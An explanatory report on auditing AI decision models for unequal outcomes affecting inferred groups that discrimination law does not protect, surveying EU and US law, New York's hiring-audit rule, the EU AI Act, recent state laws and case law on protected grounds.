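# Auditing AI models for unequal outcomes across inferred groups that discrimination law does not protect

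## Inferred clusters and the basic ideas of discrimination law

An algorithmic fairness audit checks whether a computer model gives worse results to some groups of people than to others. Banks, insurers, employers and hospitals use such models to help decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs, whom to hire and whom to treat. Auditors usually define the groups by protected grounds, the few characteristics, such as sex and ethnicity, on which discrimination law restricts unequal treatment.

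Models also group people by characteristics that no discrimination statute lists. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes car insurers in the Netherlands that charged more to customers whose apartment number included a letter, such as 4A or 20C. Customers at such addresses can pay more even if men and women, or white and Black customers, pay the same on average, in which case an audit by sex and ethnicity would find no difference.

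### How a model comes to treat people as a group

Most of these models come from machine learning, in which a program searches past records for correlations and uses them to predict new cases. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give the example of a spam filter. Its developers feed the program a million old emails, 60 per cent of which people have marked as spam, and it finds the features that correlate with spam, such as certain words, spelling errors, the length of the message and the sender. The program might find that a message with features A, B, C and D has a 99 per cent chance of being spam. A bank can use its old loans in the same way and might find that people with features E, F, G and H have a 5 per cent chance of not repaying.

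Everyone with those features gets the same prediction and, if the bank acts on its predictions, the same terms. This makes them a group for the bank's purposes, even if nobody intended it, named the group or looked at who was in it. Such a group is an inferred cluster. The term also covers a group that an auditor assembles afterwards from patterns in people's data. Real models may combine far more than four features, often in ways that nobody could write as a short rule, but people with similar data still tend to get similar scores.

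Wachter (2022) argues in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* that companies have little incentive to find out who is in a group, because the method works without that knowledge, and that people very often do not know they belong to such a group. The group may also be short-lived. In the interview *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups from AI-generated unfair outcomes?*, Wachter and Sutcliffe (2022) discuss an applicant who loses out on a job because of their browser today and is held back by their shopping habits tomorrow.

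Grouping people is not wrong in itself. An employer who asks for Spanish speakers also sorts applicants into groups, and Wachter thinks it would be "mad to ban all attempts at grouping".

### Three kinds of group

Wachter, who works on law and technology at Oxford, divides the groups on which a model can base decisions into three kinds, by whether the law protects them and whether people can understand them.

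**Protected groups and their proxies.** A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that correlates with a protected ground. Postcode is the usual example. A company that wanted to turn away applicants of one ethnicity could reject them by postcode and hide its motive. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius suspect that this kind of discrimination is more often accidental. For example, a model might use postcode because it predicts late payment, and nobody notices that it also predicts skin colour.

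Some unprotected groups are ones that people can understand. Wachter's examples include dog owners, "sad teens", video gamers, single parents, gamblers and the poor, all of which are already used for purposes such as advertising and personalised pricing. People could form such groups long before computers, but a model makes it possible to find a correlation that nobody knew about and attach consequences to it. If a lender's data linked video games to low earnings, gamers could lose out on loans even if no lender had ever held an opinion about them.

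**Incomprehensible groups.** Some groups are defined by features that mean nothing to a human observer, such as single pixels in a picture, the movement of a mouse across a web page, or electronic signals from a device. Others are defined by ordinary features but have boundaries that make no sense to people. Wachter gives the example of a program that divides people into friendship clusters by how often they use particular words in their posts. Anyone can understand word frequency, but the boundaries between the clusters don't correspond to any kind of person that people would recognise.

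Dog owners and mouse-movement clusters are both unlisted clusters, meaning they are neither a protected ground nor a stand-in for one. This similarity matters more for the law than the difference between them. An incomprehensible cluster is an unlisted cluster whose defining features or boundaries people cannot describe in ordinary words.

Whether a cluster is unlisted is a question of fact, and the answer can change once somebody checks. Suppose a model marks down applicants with a certain pattern of mouse movement, and people with a hand tremor tend to produce that pattern. The pattern is as unintelligible as before, but it is now a proxy for disability. Wachter defines any group with a demonstrable link to a protected ground as a proxy, which raises no new problem for the law. In practice, however, someone has to know what the members of a cluster have in common before they can look for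 that link, and nobody knows this about incomprehensible clusters.

### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination law forbids unequal treatment only when it is connected to a protected ground in one of two ways.

The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), usually known as the Racial Equality Directive, defines direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule's user can show that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The directive covers education, healthcare, housing and the sale of goods and services to the public, as well as employment. Other EU directives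 use similar definitions for sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but the last four are protected only in employment.

American lawyers speak of disparate treatment and disparate impact, which correspond roughly to direct and indirect discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (U.S. Code *§ 2000e–2*), the main US statute on discrimination at work, prohibits employers from refusing to hire someone, or treating them worse, because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer may also be liable for a practice that causes a disparate impact on one of those grounds, unless the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".

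Indirect discrimination is the more useful idea for models because it does not depend on intent. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, stresses that under European law the effect of a practice counts, so a company cannot avoid liability by proving that it meant no harm. A bank can therefore discriminate indirectly without knowing what its model is doing. But the claimant must still connect the disadvantage to a protected ground. In an example from the same paper, an online shop finds that users of a certain browser are willing to pay more and raises its prices for them. If the browser is not a proxy for a protected ground, discrimination law does not apply to the higher price.

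In the United States, federal agencies are moving away from disparate-impact liability. In June 2026 the Department of Justice announced, in *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, were unconstitutional because they made employers liable for unequal outcomes without regard to likely intent. Two months earlier, the federal regulator of consumer finance had finalised a rule ending its use of disparate impact in credit cases, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Title VII still contains its disparate-impact provision, however, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it and under state laws, as HR Law Watch notes in *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal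 Scrutiny* (2026). These changes affect only people the law lists, since members of unlisted clusters already had no disparate-impact claim.

### The electricity deposit

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius give an example that isolates the effect of a link to a protected ground. An electricity company looks through five years of records and identifies a group of customers who drive model X of car brand Y, live in postcode ABCD and were born between 1981 and 1987. Of these customers, 5 per cent ran into serious payment trouble and then became unreachable, leaving an average debt of 1,000 euros each. The company never had to write off a debt from their neighbours who drive other cars or were born in other years. So it asks new customers who fit the description for a deposit of 1,000 euros, and asks the neighbours for 100.

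In one version of the story, 90 per cent of the people who fit the description have dark skin, while 95 per cent of the neighbours are white. Although the company does not know this, dark-skinned customers have a high chance of facing the large deposit, and white customers almost never do. This looks like indirect discrimination. The Racial Equality Directive covers services, so a customer who could show the pattern could make the company justify the practice, which might be difficult. Avoiding bad debts is presumably a legitimate aim. But a 5 per cent chance of losing 1,000 euros is an average loss of 50 euros per customer, and a court could well ask why a deposit of twenty times that amount is necessary.

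In the other version, the car, postcode and birth years do not predict ethnicity or sex, so the group has the same ethnic make-up and share of women as the country as a whole. The authors add that it has the same mix of ages too, which cannot be right for people who were all born within seven years of each other. The error matters little, since the EU directive on age applies only to employment, and another detail, such as the day of the week on which people pay their bills, could replace the birth years. The authors also concede that the example is far-fetched and serves only for analysis.

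The debts and deposits are the same in this second version. The average loss is still 50 euros, but under the directives the company no longer has to explain anything.

### Why the neutral version may still be unfair

Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius do not think that every such practice is unfair. They give three reasons why one might be.

One reason to object to such treatment is that it can deepen existing inequality. If the people who fit the description are mostly poor and their neighbours are better off, the people with the least money have to find the largest deposit, and a bank that has noticed the same pattern may also charge them more interest. An online store in the United States charged less in big cities, where customers could walk to a competitor, and more in the countryside, where the nearest shop might be hours away. Americans in large cities are richer on average, so the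 richer customers got the lower prices, probably without anyone having planned it. This reason is serious, but it covers only some clusters and doesn't help a cluster of people with average incomes.

Another reason is that the criteria seem irrelevant. A customer may accept that a lender looks at their salary but still resent paying more because of their car. The Dutch house numbers provoke the same reaction, since a letter after the number has no obvious connection with driving. This hardly matters to the insurer as long as the correlation holds. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius are careful to call such criteria *seemingly* irrelevant, since a criterion can predict risk without having an obvious connection to it. How much an unexplained correlation can justify is a large and separate question.

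Another complaint is that the prediction is wrong about many individuals. Alice has to pay the deposit because she fits the description, though she has never missed a payment. The prediction is wrong about 95 per cent of the group, and they all pay the deposit too. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives a similar example, in which 80 per cent of the people in a postcode pay their bills late and a firm refuses loans to everyone who lives there, including the 20 per cent who pay on time. Taken alone, this complaint would rule out every decision based on statistics, because any such decision will be wrong about somebody. A lender who goes by salary, for example, will turn away some people who would have repaid. The complaint has more force when the errors are frequent and the stakes are high. The deposit's errors are frequent, since most of the people who pay it would never have run up the debt it covers.

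Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius also warn that the two versions of the story are hard to separate in practice. In many countries income correlates with skin colour, so a rule that harms the poor will often harm ethnic minorities too. A minority may also get more than its share of wrong predictions, because there is less data about minorities and a pattern that holds for the majority may fail for them.

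Wachter, by contrast, holds that these new groups typically do not map onto protected ones. The two views are compatible if they concern different thresholds. A cluster that is 13 per cent ethnic minority, against 10 per cent of the population, is not neutral, but its members would struggle to show the "particular disadvantage" that the directive requires. Many real clusters probably fall between the two versions of the electricity company, with a link to a protected ground that is real but too weak to win a case.

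### Protection and auditing

The first question about the people in the neutral version is whether the law should protect them. If it did, they could demand a justification from the company, as the dark-skinned customers can. But Wachter says in the interview that anything could be a group, even Labrador owners who speak Spanish, and she does not want to protect every conceivable one. A legislator or a court would need reasons for choosing some clusters over others. Existing law already has some, such as whether people can change the characteristic and whether the group has suffered in the past.

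An audit only establishes how a cluster fares. It doesn't give anyone a right to sue or oblige anyone to justify a deposit. One reason to audit anyway is that, without an audit, the customers in both versions are in much the same position, because each sees a demand for 1,000 euros but not that the neighbours pay 100.

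## Which groups current fairness audits cover

Auditors can find a gap like the one between the 1,000-euro and the 100-euro deposit only if they compare the people on either side of it. They usually choose which groups to compare before they see any results. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) points out that most methods for dealing with bias need data on demographic groups, typically legally protected ones. Some methods do not need groups chosen in advance, but none of the laws below requires them.

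An audit also needs a bias metric, the quantity it compares across groups. Holstege and colleagues examined a formula that the Dutch student-finance agency used to look for misuse of grants, and their metric was the share of students it labelled high risk. Other audits compare how often a model is right. The metric doesn't determine which groups to compare, since an auditor could calculate the share of high-risk labels in the same way for women, students from one village or people who apply at night.

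### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

Hiring audits usually measure the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who get the job or reach the next round. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If an employer selects 30 per cent of white applicants and 21 per cent of Black applicants, and no group has a rate above 30 per cent, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 21/30, or 0.7.

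Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence that a selection procedure has an adverse impact on the group. The rule comes from US federal agencies' 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which apply it to race, sex and ethnic groups. ASE's *What's New at the EEOC* describes the Guidelines as the longstanding framework of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) for evaluating employment tests.

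The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people. An employer whose test falls below 0.8 hasn't necessarily broken the law, because it can still show that the test is job-related. The ratio also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a bank approves 98 per cent of one group and 96 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.98, well above 0.8, although the bank turns down the second group twice as often.

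### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires some employers to calculate the impact ratio. The law, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post the results publicly and tell candidates about the tool (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

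The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women or Asian men. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor bases the ratios on the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although a plaintiff's lawyer might use the published figure in a lawsuit.

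The city took these categories from the EEO-1, a form on which larger US employers report the sex, race and ethnicity of their staff to the EEOC. The form doesn't cover age or disability, so the compulsory audit omits them even though discrimination law protects people on both grounds. The audit also doesn't have to cover unlisted groups, such as the users of one browser. The law sets only a minimum, so an auditor could add a ratio for such a group, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor and has little reason to ask for another number that might look bad.

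Enforcement has been patchy even where audits are compulsory. The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one problem among 32 companies. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff also checked 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the city had missed. The city agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but they would still compare the same groups.

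### A cluster that the audit misses

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and an automated tool selects 200 of them. Half of the applicants are women, and the tool selects 100 women and 100 men. Of the 1,000 applicants, 75 women and 75 men used one particular browser.

| Applicants | Number | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Men | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Users of the browser | 150 | 12 | 8% |
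| Everyone else | 850 | 188 | 22.1% |

The impact ratio by sex is 20/20, or 1.0. The ratio for the browser users is 8/22.1, or 0.36, less than half the four-fifths threshold. If the browser is equally common in every ethnic group, and the tool otherwise treats those groups alike, the ratios by race will also be close to 1.0. The audit passes in the sense that every ratio it must include is above 0.8.

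The gap between browser users and other applicants does not appear in the comparison by sex because the women and the men each include 75 browser users and 425 other applicants. The tool could reject all 150 browser users, and the ratio by sex would still be 1.0 as long as it selected equal numbers of women and men from the rest. A more accurate audit by sex would not reveal the gap, since the figures for women and men are already correct.

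The audit could also pass if the browser were a strong proxy for sex. Suppose all 150 users are women and the selection rates stay about the same. The tool then selects 12 of these women, 77 of the other 350 women and 111 of the 500 men. In total, it selects 89 women and 111 men, a ratio of 0.80, which just clears the threshold, and the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. A woman who knew about the browser might have a good argument that the tool indirectly discriminates against women, but she wouldn't learn about it from the audit. Because sex is on the list, the auditor checks the average for women, but that average can mask the bad treatment of a minority of them, much as it did for the mixed-sex cluster.

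Auditors cannot calculate a ratio for every browser, postcode and shopping habit, and some clusters will do badly by chance. If an auditor had picked this browser in advance, a shortfall this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten thousand audits. But an auditor who tested a million clusters of the same size should expect to find several such shortfalls even if the tool chose people at random. Adding every conceivable group to Local Law 144 would therefore not work, and any wider audit needs a way to choose which groups to test.

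### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 names no groups in its main provisions on bias, Articles 10 and 27. These provisions apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include systems for hiring, judging creditworthiness, and pricing life and health insurance. Car insurance isn't on the list, so the Dutch insurers that charged more for an apartment number with a letter in it would have had no duties under either article.

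Article 10 binds the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must examine training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits (European Commission, *Article 10*). It must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

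The three are alternatives, so the article covers more than discrimination law does. A bias could harm fundamental rights without following any protected ground. For example, a system for public benefits might wrongly turn away people who fill in the form on an old phone, and they could argue that this interferes with their right to social security. On this reading, the provider should have looked for the problem whether or not having an old phone is a proxy for a protected ground.

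The browser users have a weaker case, because a private employer's refusal to hire someone isn't obviously an interference with a fundamental right. The Act is ambiguous enough that a provider could argue that bias against these users affects only their interests. The users could answer that the Act's phrase "negative impact" on rights sounds like less than a violation, and that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also includes the right to work.

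Even under the broad reading, Article 10 requires less than New York's audit rules do. It doesn't specify a bias metric or threshold, or require the provider to publish a comparison. It covers the data that go into a system, so a provider could examine them carefully and still not know how the system treats an employer's actual applicants.

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers (organisations that use an AI system) to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. It applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, but not to ordinary private employers. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, the assessment must cover the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" and the specific risks of harm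 to them, and the deployer must notify the authorities of the results.

This wording can cover an unlisted cluster. A bank could name gig workers, recent graduates or people without a credit history, groups whose members need not share a protected ground. But the bank has to think of the group first, because it makes the assessment before the system has treated any customers badly. Although it must update the assessment if it thinks something has changed, the article doesn't tell it to search its results for new groups. Incomprehensible clusters will in practice never appear in an assessment, since no one could write down who is in them.

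*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It kept the wording on biases and affected groups but postponed the duties in Articles 10 and 27, which do not yet apply as of December 2026. For hiring, credit and the other listed uses, they will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

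The Omnibus also changed how companies may use sensitive data. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, which makes it hard to audit for bias on those grounds. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if other data was not enough and they followed strict safeguards. A new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, extends this permission to deployers and to other AI systems, but it "does not create any obligation" to look for bias in these added cases.

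The permission in Article 4a matters when an auditor wants to check whether the cluster of browser users is really unlisted or whether the browser is a proxy for ethnicity or disability. That check requires some information about ethnicity or disability, and the article gives more organisations a lawful way to use it. The permission makes little difference to a simple comparison of browser users with everybody else, because browser choice is not special category data.

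### Colorado, Illinois and California

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 would have brought the state closer to the EU's system by requiring impact assessments, risk programmes and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset*, 2026). The Act defined algorithmic discrimination by a list of protected classes, so these duties would have helped users of a particular browser only if they could show a link to one of those classes.

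Colorado postponed its AI Act from February to 30 June 2026. A federal lawsuit then challenged the law, and Attorney General Phillip Weiser said the state would not enforce it over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*. The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The replacement applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a pending challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

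The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), requires no bias audit or impact assessment, but gives rights to individuals. A company must tell people before it uses automated technology to influence an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan, a home or insurance. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what role the technology played. The person can then ask what kinds of personal data the system used and where the data came from, correct factual errors, and have a human reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". Worse prices or terms can also count as an adverse outcome if they are bad enough to limit a person's access to the service.

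These rights don't depend on group membership, so they cover a rejected applicant who used the browser with the lower selection rate, as well as someone in a cluster that nobody could describe. In this respect, the new law covers unlisted clusters more fully than the old one would have. But the rights apply only to individual cases. The applicant might discover that the employer collected browser data, but not that the tool selected 8 per cent of this browser's users and 22.1 per cent of everyone else. The human reviewer may not discover this disparity either, because they see only one application. The right to correct errors won't help, because the browser record is accurate and the law doesn't require companies to correct scores or predictions. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and discrimination claims must still be brought under existing anti-discrimination laws.

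Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act that took effect on 1 January 2026 require employers to give notice when they use AI and prohibit its discriminatory use in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The prohibition covers discriminatory effects as well as intentions and specifically forbids employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected class. It applies only if the people disadvantaged belong to a class that the act already protects. The amendments don't require a bias audit.

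California adopted two sets of rules in 2025. The Civil Rights Council's employment discrimination regulations have explicitly covered automated systems since October 2025, but only on protected grounds. Employers don't have to test for bias under these regulations, but testing, or the lack of it, is relevant evidence if someone sues. Under separate regulations from the state's privacy agency, from 1 January 2027 people can get notice and information about automated technology that makes significant decisions about them, and can in some cases opt out. As in Colorado, members of an unlisted cluster have these rights as individuals, so nobody has to compare the cluster with other people.

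### The federal retreat from disparate impact

Companies have a strong reason to audit by protected ground if they can be liable for unintended disparate impact. The US federal government has been weakening that reason since President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025. The order told agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible (Harrold, *HUD Proposes Eliminating Disparate Impact Regulations*). It could not repeal any statute, so agencies have been changing their regulations and enforcement policies, and they have gone further in some areas than in others.

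The changes for organisations that receive federal money are final. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids these organisations to discriminate by race, color or national origin. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the provisions on policies with a discriminatory effect from its Title VI regulations (AJJCS, *DOJ Final Rule Eliminating Disparate Impact Liability*, 2025). The Department of Health and Human Services did the same on 24 July 2026, effective immediately and without inviting public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

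The credit rule is also in force, but a court could still set it aside. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts that the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had referred to an "effects test", another name for disparate impact, since 1977. The new version says that the act doesn't provide for such a test. Advocacy groups and private companies sued. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) mentions services for detecting bias in credit models when describing the plaintiffs, so part of the auditing business seems to regard the rule as a threat. The plaintiffs didn't ask the court to suspend the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that it took effect on 21 July 2026 and that the written arguments will continue into January 2027.

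On 14 January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed deleting its disparate impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act. These regulations, which HUD (2026) traces to a 2013 rule, set out what each side must prove in such a case. The department had already withdrawn guidance and decided to prioritize intentional discrimination, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. Deleting the regulations would not by itself end disparate impact cases, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act allows them.

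In September 2026, however, fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would keep enforcing federal and state civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare, according to the fair-housing organisation NFHA (2026).

The retreat from disparate impact takes no legal claims away from unlisted clusters, because they never had any of this kind. Federal credit law does give every rejected applicant, whatever their group, a right to a notice with reasons, and Colorado's new law accepts that notice in place of its own if it contains the same information. The retreat may still hurt unlisted clusters indirectly. A lender that tests its model for disparate impact has to keep records of outcomes and employ people who can analyse them, and it could use both to compare other groups. If it stops testing because the legal risk has gone, it will probably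 not start again to check outcomes for unlisted clusters, such as applicants who use a particular browser.

In employment, the retreat extends to a tool used in audits. The EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, including its version of the four-fifths rule. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. According to the National Law Review, which reported the plan before any final rule had appeared, the rescission would not bind other agencies that use the Guidelines. Auditors could still calculate the ratio of two groups' selection rates, but they could no longer cite the EEOC's guidelines to treat a ratio of 0.7 as evidence of adverse impact.

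The EEOC (2026) has also proposed to abolish the EEO-1 and its other workforce reports. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the commissioners voted 2-1 to publish the proposal, which still needs public comment and a final vote. Commissioner Kotagal defended collecting demographic data, arguing that it helps identify disparate impact. Abolition would also affect New York City, because Local Law 144 bases its audit categories on what employers must report on the EEO-1. The city may then need to make its own list and decide which groups to include.

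## How a ground comes to be protected in US and European law

Legislators and judges have for decades drawn up lists of groups to determine who can demand a justification for unequal treatment. How a new group is added depends on the wording of the law. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius distinguish closed, semi-closed and open lists of protected grounds.

### Closed, semi-closed and open lists

A closed list protects only the grounds it names. The EU's Employment Equality Directive, for example, covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, so a worker who is disadvantaged for any other reason cannot use it. Only the legislature can add a ground. This is unusually hard in the EU, because the treaty article behind such directives requires every government in the Council to agree and the European Parliament to consent. The article itself covers only those four grounds plus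 sex and racial or ethnic origin, so the EU couldn't use it to protect users of a particular browser even if every government agreed.

Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) notes in *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* that member states may adopt stricter rules than the EU directives require. France, for example, added place of residence to its list of protected grounds in 2014, which might help a customer who pays more because of an apartment number.

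A semi-closed list gives examples of protected grounds and leaves room for others. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, genetic features, language, property, birth, disability, age and several more. A court can add a ground, but it should resemble the named ones. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius warn that a court may also take a ground's absence from the list as a sign that it deserves less protection.

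An open list names no grounds, so a ground does not have to be added to it to be covered. Article 20 of the Charter says only that "everyone is equal before the law", which in theory covers unequal treatment by type of car as much as by ethnicity. Courts still demand much better reasons for treating people differently by ethnicity than by type of car.

The table shows what a job applicant rejected because of their browser would have to prove under each kind of list, assuming the law applied to the employer.

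| List | Example | Who can add a ground | What the applicant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | EU equality directives | The legislature | A link between the browser and a listed ground |
| Semi-closed | Article 21 of the Charter | The legislature or a court | That browser choice resembles the listed grounds |
| Open | Article 20 of the Charter | Nobody needs to | That the employer treated comparable applicants differently without good reason |

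Closed lists have advantages, although the open list looks best for the applicant. Businesses can tell in advance what they may not do, and elected politicians choose the grounds. Legislators can also write rules to fit each ground. For instance, employers must make reasonable accommodation for disability, while religious organisations may sometimes prefer staff of their own faith. A parliament that added video gamers would have to decide whether they needed special rules too. Under an open list, courts work out such details case by case, which takes time and depends on who sues.

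### Four claims under a closed list

Four rulings of the EU's Court of Justice on the Employment Equality Directive show how much a closed list can stretch.

In *Chacón Navas* (2006), a Spanish catering company dismissed Sonia Chacón Navas after she had been off sick for several months. The Spanish court asked whether sickness was a kind of disability or, if not, a further ground that the directive should cover. The Court of Justice ruled that sickness was not in itself a disability, which it defined as a limitation that hinders someone's working life and will probably last a long time. It also ruled that sickness could not be added as a separate ground because the directive's list was exhaustive. In 2013 the Court accepted that an illness can count as a disability if it causes such a long-term limitation. Members of a new cluster therefore have to fit the definition of a listed ground, and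 cannot win by arguing that their position is much like that of a protected group.

*Kaltoft* (2014) confirmed this. A Danish municipality dismissed Karsten Kaltoft, a childminder, after fifteen years. He believed the reason was his obesity, while the municipality said there were fewer children to look after. The Court held that EU law does not prohibit discrimination because of obesity as such, but that obesity can be a disability if it limits a person's working life in the long term. It left the Danish court to decide whether Kaltoft's did. Disability law could protect some inferred clusters in the same way, such as the applicants whose hand tremor affects how they move a mouse.

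Kaltoft could not rely on the Charter's broader list either. The Charter binds member states only when they implement EU law, and no EU law dealt with obesity at work, so the Court did not have to decide whether obesity was a ground "such as" those in Article 21. Workers have since relied on Article 21 against private employers in disputes over religion, but a directive already covered those disputes. Because the directive's list is closed, a worker in an unlisted cluster may be unable to rely on the Charter's semi-closed list.

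Sharon Coleman, a legal secretary in London, was not disabled but cared for a disabled son. She said that her firm had treated her worse than parents of non-disabled children and had driven her out. In *Coleman* (2008), the Court sided with her, holding that an employer discriminates directly if it treats an employee worse because of her child's disability. The ruling allowed more people to rely on the listed grounds without adding a new one. Wachter cites the case for its remark that the directive cannot extend beyond those grounds.

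The Court applied similar reasoning to ethnicity in *CHEZ* (2015). In a mainly Roma district, a Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up, too high for customers to read. A shopkeeper there who was not Roma could still complain of discrimination. Wachter notes that actual disadvantage was enough, and the victims did not have to share a group identity. The ruling matters for inferred clusters because they rarely match a protected group exactly. If 90 per cent of the people facing the 1,000-euro electricity deposit have dark skin, the other 10 per cent might also be able to sue.

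David Parris's claim failed because it depended on combining two grounds, sexual orientation and age. His pension scheme at Trinity College Dublin paid a survivor's pension only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until 2011, when Parris was 64, so no gay member born before 1951 could have met the condition under Irish law. In *Parris* (2016), the Court found no unlawful discrimination on either ground alone, and held that combining them created "no new category of discrimination".

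Models often use combinations of characteristics, so *Parris* could matter a great deal for them. A hiring tool might mark down older gay men without marking down older applicants or gay applicants in general. Under *Parris*, those men would have no claim, even though both characteristics are protected. New York's hiring audits must compare some combinations, so they can find a kind of gap for which a European claimant could get no remedy. A 2023 EU directive recognises discrimination on combined grounds, but only in pay and only if one ground is sex.

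Wachter concludes from these cases that the Court is very unlikely to protect video gamers or dog owners. That seems right, because neither playing video games nor owning a dog is a listed ground. The judges have read disability fairly broadly and have allowed people to sue over someone else's disability or ethnicity, but each of these extensions started from a listed ground.

### "Other status" in the European Convention

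The European Convention on Human Rights, which dates from 1950, has a semi-closed list that courts have had much longer to interpret. Article 14 prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, race, language, religion, property, birth "or other status". The Convention is a treaty of the Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and is separate from the EU.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg reads "other status" in line with the named examples, so not every difference between people counts. But it has interpreted the phrase broadly, to include sexual orientation, HIV status, place of residence and immigration status, though it reviews the last of these less strictly because it regards migration as a choice. In *Clift v. United Kingdom* (2010), the Court even accepted the length of a prison sentence. Sean Clift was serving eighteen years, and prisoners with fixed sentences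 of fifteen years or more needed a minister's approval for early release, unlike those with shorter ones. The Court rejected the British government's argument that a status had to be something like an innate characteristic.

*Clift* gives some support for protecting inferred clusters, because the prisoners had nothing in common except an official decision about them. The Dutch drivers with a letter in their apartment number could also cite the Court's acceptance of place of residence as a protected ground. But Article 14 applies only to the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights, and none of them clearly covers the price of car insurance. A later protocol has a broader scope, though only twenty states had joined it by October 2020. The Convention also binds states rather than companies, so a driver would have to argue that the Netherlands had failed to protect people from its insurers.

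Even a driver who met these requirements would probably lose on justification. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius explain that the Court demands "very weighty" reasons for unequal treatment by ethnicity, sex or sexual orientation, and reviews more neutral grounds less strictly. An insurer's accident statistics might well justify a surcharge on apartment 4A.

### American statutes

American discrimination statutes have closed lists of protected grounds, and Congress usually protects a new ground by passing a new statute. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, it passed a law against age discrimination at work in 1967, a broad disability law in 1990 and a law protecting genetic information in 2008. These statutes bind private businesses as well as government, though each covers only certain fields.

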